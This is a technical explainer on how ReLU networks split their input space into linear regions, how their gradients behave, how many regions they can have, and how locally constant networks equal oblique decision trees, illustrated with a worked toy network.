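# Piecewise-Linear Neural Networks as Locally Constant Functions and Decision Trees

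## ReLU networks, gradients and decision trees

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden units compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input space into regions and is a linear function of its inputs within each one. A decision tree also divides the input space into regions, by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to each input, and it gives one answer per region. Because both models use flat boundaries, one can build a network that computes exactly what a decision tree computes, or rewrite a trained ReLU network as a tree. Both constructions depend on the same fact about the network's gradient. They are easy to confuse, but they produce different kinds of tree.

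### A network with two hidden units

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from the input features through one or more layers of hidden units to an output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get z. It then applies the ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) writes the whole network as alternating affine maps (weighted sums plus constants) and ReLUs, ending with an affine map so that the output can be negative. Most of the literature says "linear" instead of "affine", although *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a "piecewise linear" function is, strictly speaking, piecewise affine.

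Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, draw a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two input features, x1 and x2, and two hidden units in successive layers. The second unit receives the raw features as well as the output of the first:

z1 = x1 − x2 + 1, and a1 = max(0, z1)

z2 = −4x1 + x2 + 4·a1 + 4, and a2 = max(0, z2)

Their figure gives z2 as −4x1 + x2 + 4 when the first unit is off and −3x2 + 8 when it is on, so the coefficient on a1 must be 4. The figure stops at the hidden units, so this example adds an output, f = a2 − a1.

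For the input (0, 0), the first unit computes z1 = 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so a1 = 1. The second computes z2 = 0 + 0 + 4·1 + 4 = 8, so a2 = 8. The output is f = 8 − 1 = 7.

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of an output, or of a hidden unit, with respect to the input features. It gives the rate at which f changes as x1 moves and as x2 moves. (Training relies on a different gradient, that of the error with respect to the weights.) Near (0, 0) both units have positive z, so both max operations drop out. Then a1 is x1 − x2 + 1 and a2 is −3x2 + 8, and subtracting gives

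f = −x1 − 2x2 + 7.

The input gradient is therefore (−1, −2). Moving from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) raises z1 to 1.1, leaves z2 at 8, and lowers f to 6.9, which matches the gradient. The second unit does not respond to x1 here because its direct weight of −4 on x1 cancels the 4 that arrives through a1. This is hard to see from the weights alone, which is partly why the gradient is a useful summary. The local linear model at (0, 0) has weights −1 and −2 and intercept 7.

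The derivatives of several units form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row per unit. At (0, 0), the Jacobian of the hidden units has rows (1, −1) for a1 and (0, −3) for a2.

### Activation patterns and linear regions

An activation pattern is the list of ones and zeros that records which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input. At (0, 0) the pattern is (1, 1). At (0, 3) the first unit is off (z1 = −2) and the second is on (z2 = 7), so the pattern is (0, 1). The output is 7 at both points, so inputs with different patterns can have the same output. The local linear model at (0, 3) is −4x1 + x2 + 4, and its gradient is quite different from the one at (0, 0).

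Papers differ on whether a unit with z exactly 0 counts as on or off. Lee and Jaakkola count it as on, as does *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, count it as off. The choice matters only for inputs where some unit has z = 0, and only the first convention fits the toy example.

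Once the pattern is fixed, every max(0, z) in the network becomes either z or 0. The network is then a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. So all inputs with the same pattern share one local linear model, and the set of those inputs is a linear region. For the pattern (1, 1), the region consists of the points where x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0 and −3x2 + 8 ≥ 0, a piece of the plane with two straight edges. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the region for any single pattern is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

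A network with n hidden units has 2^n conceivable patterns, but some may be impossible. For example, if one unit computes z = x1 and another computes z = x1 − 1, no input can turn the second on and leave the first off. A pattern is feasible if at least one input produces it.

Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, and they give a network of six hidden units that has seven regions under the finest definition and three under the coarsest. Hanin and Rolnick reserve the term for the pieces left after removing the points where the gradient jumps, and they call the set of inputs that share one pattern of on and off units an activation region. If an entire layer is off, many patterns can yield the same function, and several activation regions then merge into a single linear region. For generic weights the two counts are close, which is presumably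 why so many papers conflate the two kinds of region. The pattern-based definition is the useful one for the link with trees, because each unit's on-or-off state becomes a test.

The linear pieces of a ReLU network always meet at their boundaries, because the network is a composition of affine maps and max(0, z), which are all continuous. Conversely, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a ReLU network. Continuity therefore determines which decision trees a ReLU network can equal.

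### Three kinds of decision tree

A decision tree routes an input from a root node down to a leaf. Each node before the leaf applies one test, the result selects the branch, and the leaf holds the answer. *Programming by Rewards* (Natarajan, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a small tree that programmers wrote by hand for PROSE, a Microsoft toolkit that generates programs from examples. The tree takes a count of data items and a total count, and returns yes or no. If the total is below 10, the answer is yes when the data count is at least 6. This threshold rises to 15 for totals from 10 to 19 and to 30 for totals from 20 to 49. For totals of 50 or more, it is 60% of the total.

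All of these tests except the last compare one feature with a threshold. A tree that uses only such tests is axis-aligned, because each test cuts the input space at right angles to one axis. Its leaves correspond to boxes, some of them unbounded. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) therefore defines an axis-aligned classifier by a finite union of boxes.

The 60% test instead checks whether data − 0.6·total ≥ 0, which involves two features at once. An oblique decision tree allows such tests, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and has a constant in each leaf. Its regions are convex with slanted sides. The condition that turns on the first unit of the toy network, x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0, is an oblique test.

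A linear-leaf tree keeps the oblique tests but has a linear function in each leaf instead of a constant. Natarajan and colleagues describe such a tree as a program of nested if-then-else statements, without loops, that branches on linear functions of the inputs and returns linear functions of them. In the program for the toy network, one branch returns −x1 − 2x2 + 7 if x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0 and −3x2 + 8 ≥ 0.

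### Why researchers connected trees and networks

Decision trees are appealing because people can see how they reach a prediction. At least when the tree is small, anyone can follow the path from root to leaf and list the tests that the input passed or failed. There is no such list for a neural network, but gradient descent trains it well.

Oblique trees are hard to train directly. To find an axis-aligned split of N data points with D features, a program can sort the data along each feature and try about N·D cuts. Lee and Jaakkola note that an oblique split can separate the same points in as many ways as the sum of the binomial coefficients "N choose k" for k from 0 to D. With 100 points and ten features, a single node has about 1,000 candidate axis-aligned splits and roughly 19 trillion oblique ones.

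The first constructions turned decision trees into networks, because around 1990 trees were easier to fit. Sethi's entropy nets of 1990 are an early example. A year later, Brent's *Fast Training Algorithms for Multi-layer Neural Nets* described a method that starts by growing a tree with oblique tests. A tree with t tests has t + 1 leaves, so the network gets t units in its first hidden layer and t + 1 in its second. For example, a tree that uses four lines to split the plane into five regions becomes a network with nine hidden units. Each first-layer unit carries out one test and outputs 0 or 1. Each second-layer unit represents one leaf and switches on only when every test on the path to that leaf has the required result, which is a logical AND. Each class has an output unit that takes the OR of the leaves with its label.

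Brent wanted to make training faster. Fitting one hyperplane at a time involves far fewer parameters than fitting all the units together by back-propagation, and Brent estimated a saving by a factor of order t²/log t. Brent also concedes that on a serial computer it is better to run the tree than the network, since each input needs only the tests on its own path.

These networks used step functions, which jump from 0 to 1, where later ones use ReLUs. A step function can reproduce a tree's jumps exactly, but its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot use it to determine how to adjust the weights. Lee and Jaakkola reverse the earlier motive and use deep learning methods to train oblique trees, through what they call locally constant networks. Others, including Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, convert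 an already trained network into a tree to explain it.

### Three separate claims

Statements that "a ReLU network is a decision tree" can mean any of the following:

1. The input gradient of a ReLU network is piecewise constant.
2. A network whose output depends only on the region of the input is an oblique decision tree.
3. An ordinary ReLU network is a linear-leaf tree.

All of these are true, but they concern different functions. In the toy network, as x2 increases past 8/3 with x1 held at 2, the second unit switches off and the pattern changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Below the boundary f is −x1 − 2x2 + 7, and above it f is −x1 + x2 − 1. Both expressions equal −1/3 at the boundary, so the output does not jump, but the gradient jumps from (−1, −2) to (−1, 1). An oblique tree with different constants in two neighbouring leaves has to jump where they meet, so the output of a ReLU network,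 which is continuous, can never equal it. The gradient can equal an oblique tree with a vector in each leaf, but that tree returns the slopes of f, not f itself.

To get an oblique tree that makes predictions, we must discard the linear part and keep only the region. Suppose a lookup table returns 10 for the pattern (1, 1), 20 for (1, 0), and some constant for each of the other patterns. The output now jumps from 10 to 20 at x2 = 8/3, and the hidden units and table together form an oblique decision tree. Locally constant networks use this idea. The resulting model is different from the network that outputs f, even though the hidden units are identical.

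Thresholding the output for classification also produces jumps. If an input is classified as "yes" when f ≥ 0 and "no" otherwise, then inside the region of (1, 1) the class depends on whether −x1 − 2x2 + 7 ≥ 0, which is one more oblique test. Thresholding thus replaces each linear leaf with a final test and constant leaves below it, so the resulting classifier is an oblique tree. Kumar warns that a shallow ReLU network can reproduce a tree's decisions exactly through a threshold while its underlying score stays far from the tree's 0-or-1 function. Many different scores give the same classifier, so perfect agreement on the labels is no evidence that the gradients of the score line up with the tree's splits.

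The linear-leaf claim covers the output f itself, with no table or threshold. The tree's output is continuous because the linear functions in neighbouring leaves agree along their common boundary. The converse does not hold, because a tree with arbitrary linear functions in its leaves usually jumps at the boundaries, and no ReLU network computes a discontinuous function. A single node can avoid such jumps. *Hinge Regression Tree* (2026) uses nodes that compare two linear functions a and b, and returning the larger takes just one ReLU, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The paper infers from this that its trees have "ReLU-like expressive power". That seems right for one node, but is less clear for a deep tree with hard routing, where leaves on either side of an upper split need not agree.

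Published terminology does not always distinguish the claims clearly. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that converts a network of n neurons into an "oblique decision tree" of depth n. Each path corresponds to one activation pattern, and each leaf's value is the network's output. For a regression network, that output varies within a region, so each leaf has to contain a linear function, and the "oblique decision tree" is a linear-leaf tree.

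## How the gradient of a ReLU network divides the input space

For a fixed activation pattern, the input gradient of a ReLU network is a product of constant matrices. The same calculation gives the inequalities that bound each linear region, which determine the shape and maximum number of regions.

### Multiplying out the layers

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1, W2 and W3, and bias vectors b1, b2 and b3:

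f(x) = W3·max(0, W2·max(0, W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

Each ReLU multiplies its z by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. Stargalla and colleagues collect these factors, layer by layer, in diagonal matrices. If D1 and D2 are the matrices for the two hidden layers, then every input with the same activation pattern has the same D1 and D2, and for all of those inputs

f(x) = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3.

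Multiplying this out gives the local linear model:

weights: W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

intercept: W3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + W3·D2·b2 + b3

The weights are the gradient with respect to the input. They depend on x only through D1 and D2, so the gradient can change only where a unit switches on or off. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) states the formula for any number of layers. Monke and colleagues add an input that always equals 1 and move the biases into the weight matrices, so that one product gives both the weights and the intercept. The derivation also works for other piecewise linear activations. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) puts the slope of the activation on the diagonal. For a leaky ReLU, that slope is 1 or a small constant instead of 1 or 0.

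The toy network's second unit also receives the raw features, so its formula looks slightly different, but the method is the same. Let d1 and d2 be 1 or 0 according to whether each unit is on or off. Replacing each max by a multiplication gives

f = d2·(−4x1 + x2 + 4) + (4·d1·d2 − d1)·(x1 − x2 + 1).

Substituting the four possible pairs of values for d1 and d2 produces all four local linear models.

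The product can also be read as a sum over paths from an input feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every unit on it is on. With both units on, x1 reaches the output through the first unit alone (1·(−1) = −1), through both units (1·4·1 = 4), and through the second unit alone (−4·1 = −4). These contributions sum to −1, the first component of the gradient (−1, −2).

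### The shape of a region

The inequalities come from the same layer-by-layer argument. In the first hidden layer, each z is an affine function of x everywhere. Once the states of the first-layer units are fixed, each z in the second layer is also an affine function of x, and the same reasoning applies to later layers. A unit is on when z ≥ 0 and off when z < 0, so fixing its state restricts x to one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A region is the set of inputs that satisfy the conditions for all hidden units, so it is a convex polyhedron, possibly unbounded.

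For the toy network this gives:

| Pattern | First unit | Second unit | f | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x1 − x2 + 1 < 0 | −4x1 + x2 + 4 < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | x1 − x2 + 1 < 0 | −4x1 + x2 + 4 ≥ 0 | −4x1 + x2 + 4 | (−4, 1) |
| (1, 0) | x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0 | −3x2 + 8 < 0 | −x1 + x2 − 1 | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0 | −3x2 + 8 ≥ 0 | −x1 − 2x2 + 7 | (−1, −2) |

All four patterns are feasible. The inequality for the second unit depends on the state of the first, so the second unit's boundary has two straight pieces. It follows −4x1 + x2 + 4 = 0 where the first unit is off and −3x2 + 8 = 0 where the first unit is on. The pieces meet at (5/3, 8/3), which lies on the first unit's boundary, and all four regions touch at that point. Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes" and prove that, for almost all choices of weights, they can bend only where they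 meet the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

A region usually has fewer sides than the network has units, because many of the inequalities that define it are redundant. Stargalla and colleagues work through one region of a network with six hidden units and two inputs, x and y. The six inequalities reduce to x > 0 and y > x. Two of the others require y > 0, which follows from these, and another is 0 ≤ 0.

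### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient at an input gives the weights of the local linear model but not the intercept, because adding a constant to f changes no gradient. If the output is also known, the intercept is f(x) minus the dot product of the gradient and x. For example, at the input (0, 3), the toy network outputs 7 and the dot product is −4·0 + 1·3 = 3, so the intercept is 4.

Different regions can have the same gradient, so the gradient does not identify the region. For example, the function f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has slope 0 below x = 0, slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope 0 above 1. The two flat regions have the same gradient, but the output is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

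Neighbouring regions can have the same local linear model. If the output of the toy network were a2 − 4·a1 instead of a2 − a1, then f would be −4x1 + x2 + 4 for both activation patterns (0, 1) and (1, 1), so switching the first unit on or off would not affect f. The two patterns could still be distinguished by the gradient of a1, which is (0, 0) when the unit is off and (1, −1) when it is on.

Such exact cancellations require special weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, consider weights and biases drawn at random from continuous distributions. With probability 1, the gradient of the output then jumps wherever a unit switches, if a path of active units connects that unit to the output.

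### How the gradient can jump

The output of a ReLU network is continuous, and this restricts which gradients can sit next to each other. Suppose that two regions share a piece of the hyperplane n·x + c = 0, where n is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. Let the local linear models be g·x + h on one side and g′·x + h′ on the other. The two models must agree at every point of the shared piece. For any two of its points p and q, subtracting one equation from the other gives

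(g − g′)·(p − q) = 0.

So g − g′ is perpendicular to every direction that lies within the boundary, and only multiples of n have this property. Therefore

g − g′ = λ·n and h − h′ = λ·c

for some number λ. In other words, the slope of f along the boundary is the same on both sides, and only the slope across it can change.

In the toy network, the regions of (1, 1) and (0, 1) meet along x1 − x2 + 1 = 0, which has normal (1, −1). Their gradients differ by (−1, −2) − (−4, 1) = (3, −3) = 3·(1, −1), so λ is 3. Their intercepts, 7 and 4, also differ by 3, as they should. The regions of (1, 0) and (0, 0) meet further along the same line, where the second unit is off. Their gradients differ by (−1, 1) = −1·(1, −1), so λ is −1.

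The coefficient λ is the rate at which f changes with the output of the unit that switches. The first unit affects f directly with weight −1 and, when the second unit is on, also through that unit with weight 4. For the first unit, λ is therefore 3 when the second unit is on and −1 when it is off.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so not every piecewise constant vector field can be the gradient of one. For example, suppose the gradient were (0, 0) for x1 < 0 and (0, 1) for x1 ≥ 0. The function would be constant along the left side of the line x1 = 0 but rise with x2 along the right side, so it could not be continuous. An oblique tree can store these two vectors in its leaves, but most oblique trees with vectors in their leaves do not represent the gradient of any ReLU network.

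### The maximum number of regions

The number of regions matters for the comparison with trees because each feasible pattern becomes a leaf of the full tree. For a single hidden layer, counting the regions is a classical geometry problem, which *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) poses as how many regions n hyperplanes can split space into.

With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. The first line makes two regions. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier ones, which divide it into k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. For N hyperplanes in D dimensions, the maximum is

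C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, D),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this result from Zaslavsky and add that hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more of them meet at a point than they have to. A layer of 10 units on 2 inputs can thus produce at most 56 of its 1,024 conceivable patterns.

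That number is low because there are few inputs. When N is no larger than D, the sum equals 2^N, and every pattern is feasible for hyperplanes in general position. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a first layer of 100 units would typically divide the input space into 2^100 regions, or about 10^30.

Additional layers raise the maximum because a layer can fold its input. For a single input, the function

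t(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The inputs 0.3 and 1.7 both come out as 0.3, so if a later layer bends its output at 0.3, the whole network has a bend at both inputs. Folding again doubles the number of copies. Montúfar and colleagues apply the same idea to each of D input features, dividing the n units of a layer equally among the features. They show that with L hidden layers of width n, and n at least D, some choice of weights gives at least

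⌊n/D⌋^(D·(L − 1)) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, D)]

regions, where ⌊n/D⌋ is n/D rounded down. With two inputs and ten units per layer, this comes to 1,400 regions for two hidden layers and 35,000 for three. A single hidden layer with the same total of 30 units can have at most 466.

### The number in practice

These lower bounds are for the best possible weights, and trained networks may not have nearly as many regions. Montúfar and colleagues point out that networks with very many regions are not isolated cases, because each region has positive volume and so survives any sufficiently small change to the weights. But the change may have to be very small. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network due to Telgarsky, which uses 3n + 4 units to compute a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, most of the teeth disappeared.

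For randomly initialised networks, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, however the units are arranged in layers. Intuitively, a unit creates a new boundary on the line only where its z crosses zero. It could multiply the number of regions only if z crossed zero inside most of the regions made by earlier layers. With ordinary random weights, z does not oscillate that much, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of crossings.

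They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST to test accuracies of 95 to 98% and counted the exact number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image. At initialisation, the count was close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its initial value throughout.

The same experiments measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. For a unit with value z at x, the distance to the hyperplane on which it would switch is |z| divided by the length of the gradient of z. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the boundary of the region. At (0, 0) in the toy network, the first unit gives 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the second gives 8/3, so the nearest boundary is 0.71 away. Over 10,000 random inputs to the MNIST networks, the average distance was roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is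 the number of units. For a network of 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008, a very short distance over which to rely on one local linear model as an explanation.

In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extend the result to more dimensions. Their bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is (T·N)^D / D!, where N is the number of units, D the number of inputs and T a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The bound does not depend explicitly on depth. They expect about N^D / D! regions over the whole input space, or 96²/2 = 4,608 for a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Networks of this kind had about that many regions at initialization.

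This is almost exactly 4,657, the maximum number of regions for a single layer of 96 units. The folding construction would give the three-layer network at least 34.7 million.

Hanin and Rolnick also tried to increase the number of regions by training these networks to memorise random labels for points in the plane, since extra regions should help with that task. The number grew more when there was more to memorise, but only by a small factor, and when the task became too hard, training failed instead. This is good evidence that gradient descent does not find the exponentially folded networks, at least for small fully connected ones. It isn't a proof for trained networks in general because, as Hanin and Rolnick note, the constant T is not guaranteed to stay bounded during training.

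The result is also weaker for high-dimensional inputs than the phrase "surprisingly few" suggests. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, treats networks with no more units than inputs as a separate case. The bound for these networks is only of order 2^N, which is no better than counting all conceivable patterns. Every MNIST network with fewer than 784 hidden units falls into this case. The modest counts measured on MNIST come from lines and planes through the input space, so they do not show that the whole space has few regions.

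### Listing the regions exactly

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Deciding whether the output bends anywhere is easier for a network with one hidden layer, because a program can group the units that share a hyperplane and check whether their bends cancel, as they do in max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. With two or more hidden layers, even this question is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

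Enumeration is still practical for small networks and for slices of larger ones. Hanin and Rolnick's method adds units one at a time, from the first hidden layer to the last, and keeps a list of regions with their linear functions. If the new unit's z is positive at some corners of a region and negative at others, the unit cuts that region in two. Other algorithms start in one region and move outwards through its neighbours. In their survey, Stargalla and colleagues place a 2026 method by Gaines and Bi in that group. They also mention a 2026 method by Lezeau and colleagues that returns each connected linear region as an explicit union of polyhedra.

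SplineCam, a method by Humayun and colleagues, computes the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Its name comes from a different description of the same partition, which Balestriero and Baraniuk introduced in 2018. A max-affine spline is the maximum of several affine functions, and the ReLU is the simplest nontrivial case, the maximum of 0 and z. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed, as Monke and colleagues summarise it, that a piecewise linear network is exactly a composition of operators built from such splines. In a ReLU network, recording which affine function attains the maximum at each unit is the same as recording the activation pattern, so the spline description gives the same regions and local linear models. Its main advantage is that it also covers units that take the maximum of more than two functions, and it connects networks to the existing theory of spline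 approximation.

To compute a slice, SplineCam starts with a polygon in a plane through the input space, often one chosen to contain three training images. The hyperplanes of the first layer cut this polygon along straight lines. The program finds all the intersections, treats them as the nodes of a graph, and searches the graph for the smallest closed loops, each of which encloses one region. For every region, it combines the layers so far into one affine function, uses it to find where the next layer's units switch, and cuts the region again along those lines. The computation grows roughly as n², where n is the number of lines crossing a polygon.

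Humayun and colleagues report finding 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a randomly initialised network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 units. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 regions took about seven minutes.

They also used the method to compare two networks of the same size, each trained to output the distance from a point to an outline in an image. The network trained on the more convoluted outline had a much denser partition. This is slightly at odds with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that harder tasks add few regions, although comparing one pair of networks inside a bounded square gives weaker evidence than averaging over 40 training runs.

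*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists extending SplineCam efficiently to higher-dimensional slices as a problem for future research. For a network with thousands of inputs, a two-dimensional slice crosses only a tiny fraction of the regions, and the regions it misses may look quite different.

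## Networks that are constant in each region, and their equivalence to oblique trees

A locally constant network (LCN) has the hidden units of a ReLU network, but its output depends only on which linear region contains the input. Lee and Jaakkola prove that these networks compute exactly the same functions as oblique decision trees. Their proof shows how to convert each model into the other, though a shallow tree can require a large network and a small network can become a very large tree.

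### A table in place of the output layer

In the canonical form of an LCN, a table g replaces the output layer and holds one output for each of the 2^M conceivable patterns of M hidden units. Completing the lookup table for the toy network gives, for example,

g(1, 1) = 10, g(1, 0) = 20, g(0, 1) = 30, g(0, 0) = 40.

Only the sign of z2 matters now. The value of a1 still matters, because it feeds into z2 and helps determine whether the second unit is on.

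### From a tree to a network

Lee and Jaakkola first make every path in the tree equally long by adding dummy tests to the shorter paths. These tests have the form 0·x ≥ −1, which every input passes. A tree of depth T then has 2^T − 1 tests and 2^T leaves.

The network has a single hidden layer with one unit for each test in the tree. Each unit takes its weights and bias from its test, so it is on exactly when the input passes that test. With only one layer, no unit receives another's output, so the tests can have any weights. The table entry for a given pattern of on and off units is the value of the leaf reached by starting at the root and following the branch that each node's unit indicates. The network therefore gives the same output as the tree for every input, which proves that LCNs include all oblique trees (Theorem 2 in the paper).

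The small PROSE tree, which compares a count of data items with a total, is an example. Rearranged slightly, it has depth 3 and seven tests, so the network has seven units. The root tests total ≥ 20, the next level tests total ≥ 10 and total ≥ 50, and the bottom level tests data ≥ 6, data ≥ 15, data ≥ 30 and data − 0.6·total ≥ 0. For a total of 30 and a data count of 20, the unit for total ≥ 20 is on and the units for total ≥ 50 and data ≥ 30 are off, so the answer is no. The other four units do not affect this answer, so 16 of the 128 table entries are copies of the same leaf.

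The tree-to-network half of the equivalence is old. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) reports arriving at such a mapping and only afterwards finding that Sethi had described essentially the same one, with layers for partitioning, ANDing and ORing. In an LCN, the table replaces the ANDing and ORing layers. This makes the theorem easy to prove but hides most of the tree's logic inside g. For a tree of depth 5 with 32 leaves, the full table would have 2^31 entries, or about two billion.

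### From a network to a tree

The argument for the converse (Theorem 3) starts with a network that has one hidden unit in each layer. Any layer with several units can be split into layers of one unit each, with zero weights between units that were in the same layer. Each unit may receive the raw features and the outputs of all earlier units, as the second unit of the toy network does. Unit 1 becomes the root test, unit 2 supplies the tests at depth 2, and so on.

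In the toy network, the state of the first unit determines which formula applies to z2, so the tree is:

- If x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0, test −3x2 + 8 ≥ 0. Return 10 if the input passes and 20 if it fails.
- Otherwise, test −4x1 + x2 + 4 ≥ 0. Return 30 if the input passes and 40 if it fails.

The same argument works at any depth. Once the path to a node has fixed the states of units 1 to i − 1, z for unit i is a known affine function of the input, ω·x + β, and the node tests whether ω·x + β ≥ 0. All inputs that reach the node share those states and therefore the same ω and β, as a decision tree requires. After M tests, the path contains the whole activation pattern, and the leaf takes its value from g.

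For any input x that reaches the node, ω is the gradient of z at x and β is z − ω·x, so neither has to be derived by hand. An earlier paper, *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019), uses the same two quantities to write the inequality that each unit contributes to the boundary of a linear region.

The tree is not unique, because units from the same layer can go in any order. Three units in one layer give six possible trees, all of which compute the same function.

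The proof implies that, for a fixed number of units, putting one in each layer does not reduce what the network can represent. This depends on the direct connections from the features. If unit 2 received only a1, its gradient would always be a multiple of unit 1's gradient. The same would hold for every later unit, so all the tests in the tree would be parallel.

### Replacing the table with a second network

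The canonical form is convenient for proofs, but like the step functions in the earliest tree-based networks, it gives gradient descent no usable derivative. Lee and Jaakkola therefore define a standard form, which replaces the table with an ordinary feed-forward network, g_φ. The input to g_φ is the Jacobian of the hidden units, which contains the gradients of a1, a2 and so on with respect to the features. These gradients are constant within each region, so the output is too.

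The gradients do depend on the weights. When the toy network's first unit is on, its gradient (1, −1) is made up of the unit's weights on x1 and x2. Changing those weights changes the input of g_φ and therefore the output, so training has a usable derivative. When the unit is off, its gradient is (0, 0) whatever its weights are, and the derivative is again zero. For this reason, Lee and Jaakkola begin training with the smooth softplus function instead of ReLU. They could not start with softplus if they used a table that accepts only zeros and ones.

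Theorem 8 states that the two forms are equally expressive. For any fixed set of hidden units, every table g has an equivalent network g_φ, and every g_φ has an equivalent table. For the toy network, the correspondence is:

| Pattern | Gradient of a1 | Gradient of a2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 40 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−4, 1) | 30 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 20 |
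| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, −3) | 10 |

g_φ can be converted to a table because each pattern has exactly one Jacobian. The table entry for a pattern is the output of g_φ for that Jacobian.

The other direction requires recovering the pattern from the Jacobian, one unit at a time. Suppose we already know the states of units 1 to i − 1. Then z for unit i is a fixed function ω·x + β. There are two cases:

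- Both states are possible. Then ω cannot be zero, because z would equal β everywhere and the unit could never switch. So the gradient of the unit's output is ω, which is nonzero, when the unit is on, and zero when it is off. The gradient reveals the state.
- Only one state is possible. Then we know the state without looking at the gradient. A unit with zero weights and a bias of 1, for example, is always on, even though its gradient is always zero.

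Each pattern therefore has its own Jacobian, and there are at most 2^M Jacobians. A large enough feed-forward network can match any given outputs at finitely many points, so some g_φ reproduces the table.

It matters that g_φ receives the gradients of all the hidden units, because the gradient of the output alone does not identify the region. In the earlier example, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), the output is flat on two separate intervals, but both hidden units have slope 0 on the left interval and slope 1 on the right.

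For the toy network, g_φ can even be linear. With the table above, it is

40 − 20·∂a1/∂x1 + (10/3)·(∂a2/∂x1 + ∂a2/∂x2).

In the region of (1, 1), for example, this gives 40 − 20·1 + (10/3)·(0 − 3) = 10.

A linear g_φ is not flexible enough in general. The gradient of unit i is a combination of the feature weights of units 1 to i, so it varies in at most i independent directions. M units therefore give at most M(M + 1)/2 directions, and the constant term of g_φ adds one more. The total is 4 for two units, which have 4 leaves, but 7 for three units, which have 8 leaves, and 79 for twelve units, which have 4,096. In practice, Lee and Jaakkola also give g_φ the intercepts of the local linear models, but these vary in step with the gradients and do not raise the limit.

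The classification experiments use a linear g_φ. Each of those models is still an oblique tree, but it cannot have arbitrary values in its leaves. The full equivalence requires g_φ to have hidden layers of its own.

### Computing all the gradients in one pass

Ordinary back-propagation computes the gradient of one number at a time, whereas the standard form needs the gradients of all M hidden units. Lee and Jaakkola compute them during the forward pass. Let o_i be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, let w_i be its weights on the features, and let v_ik be its weight on the output of unit k. Then, writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the features,

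∇a_1 = o_1·w_1

∇a_i = o_i·(w_i + v_i1·∇a_1 + … + v_i,i−1·∇a_i−1).

At the input (0, 0), both units of the toy network are on. The first line gives (1, −1), and the second gives (−4, 1) + 4·(1, −1) = (0, −3), which agrees with the table.

Unit i adds up i − 1 earlier gradients, so the whole recursion takes M(M − 1)/2 steps, or Θ(M²). Running back-propagation separately for each unit repeats much of this work and, according to Lee and Jaakkola, takes Θ(M³) time. On a GPU, which can do each sum in parallel, the times fall to Θ(M) for the recursion and Θ(M²) for back-propagation.

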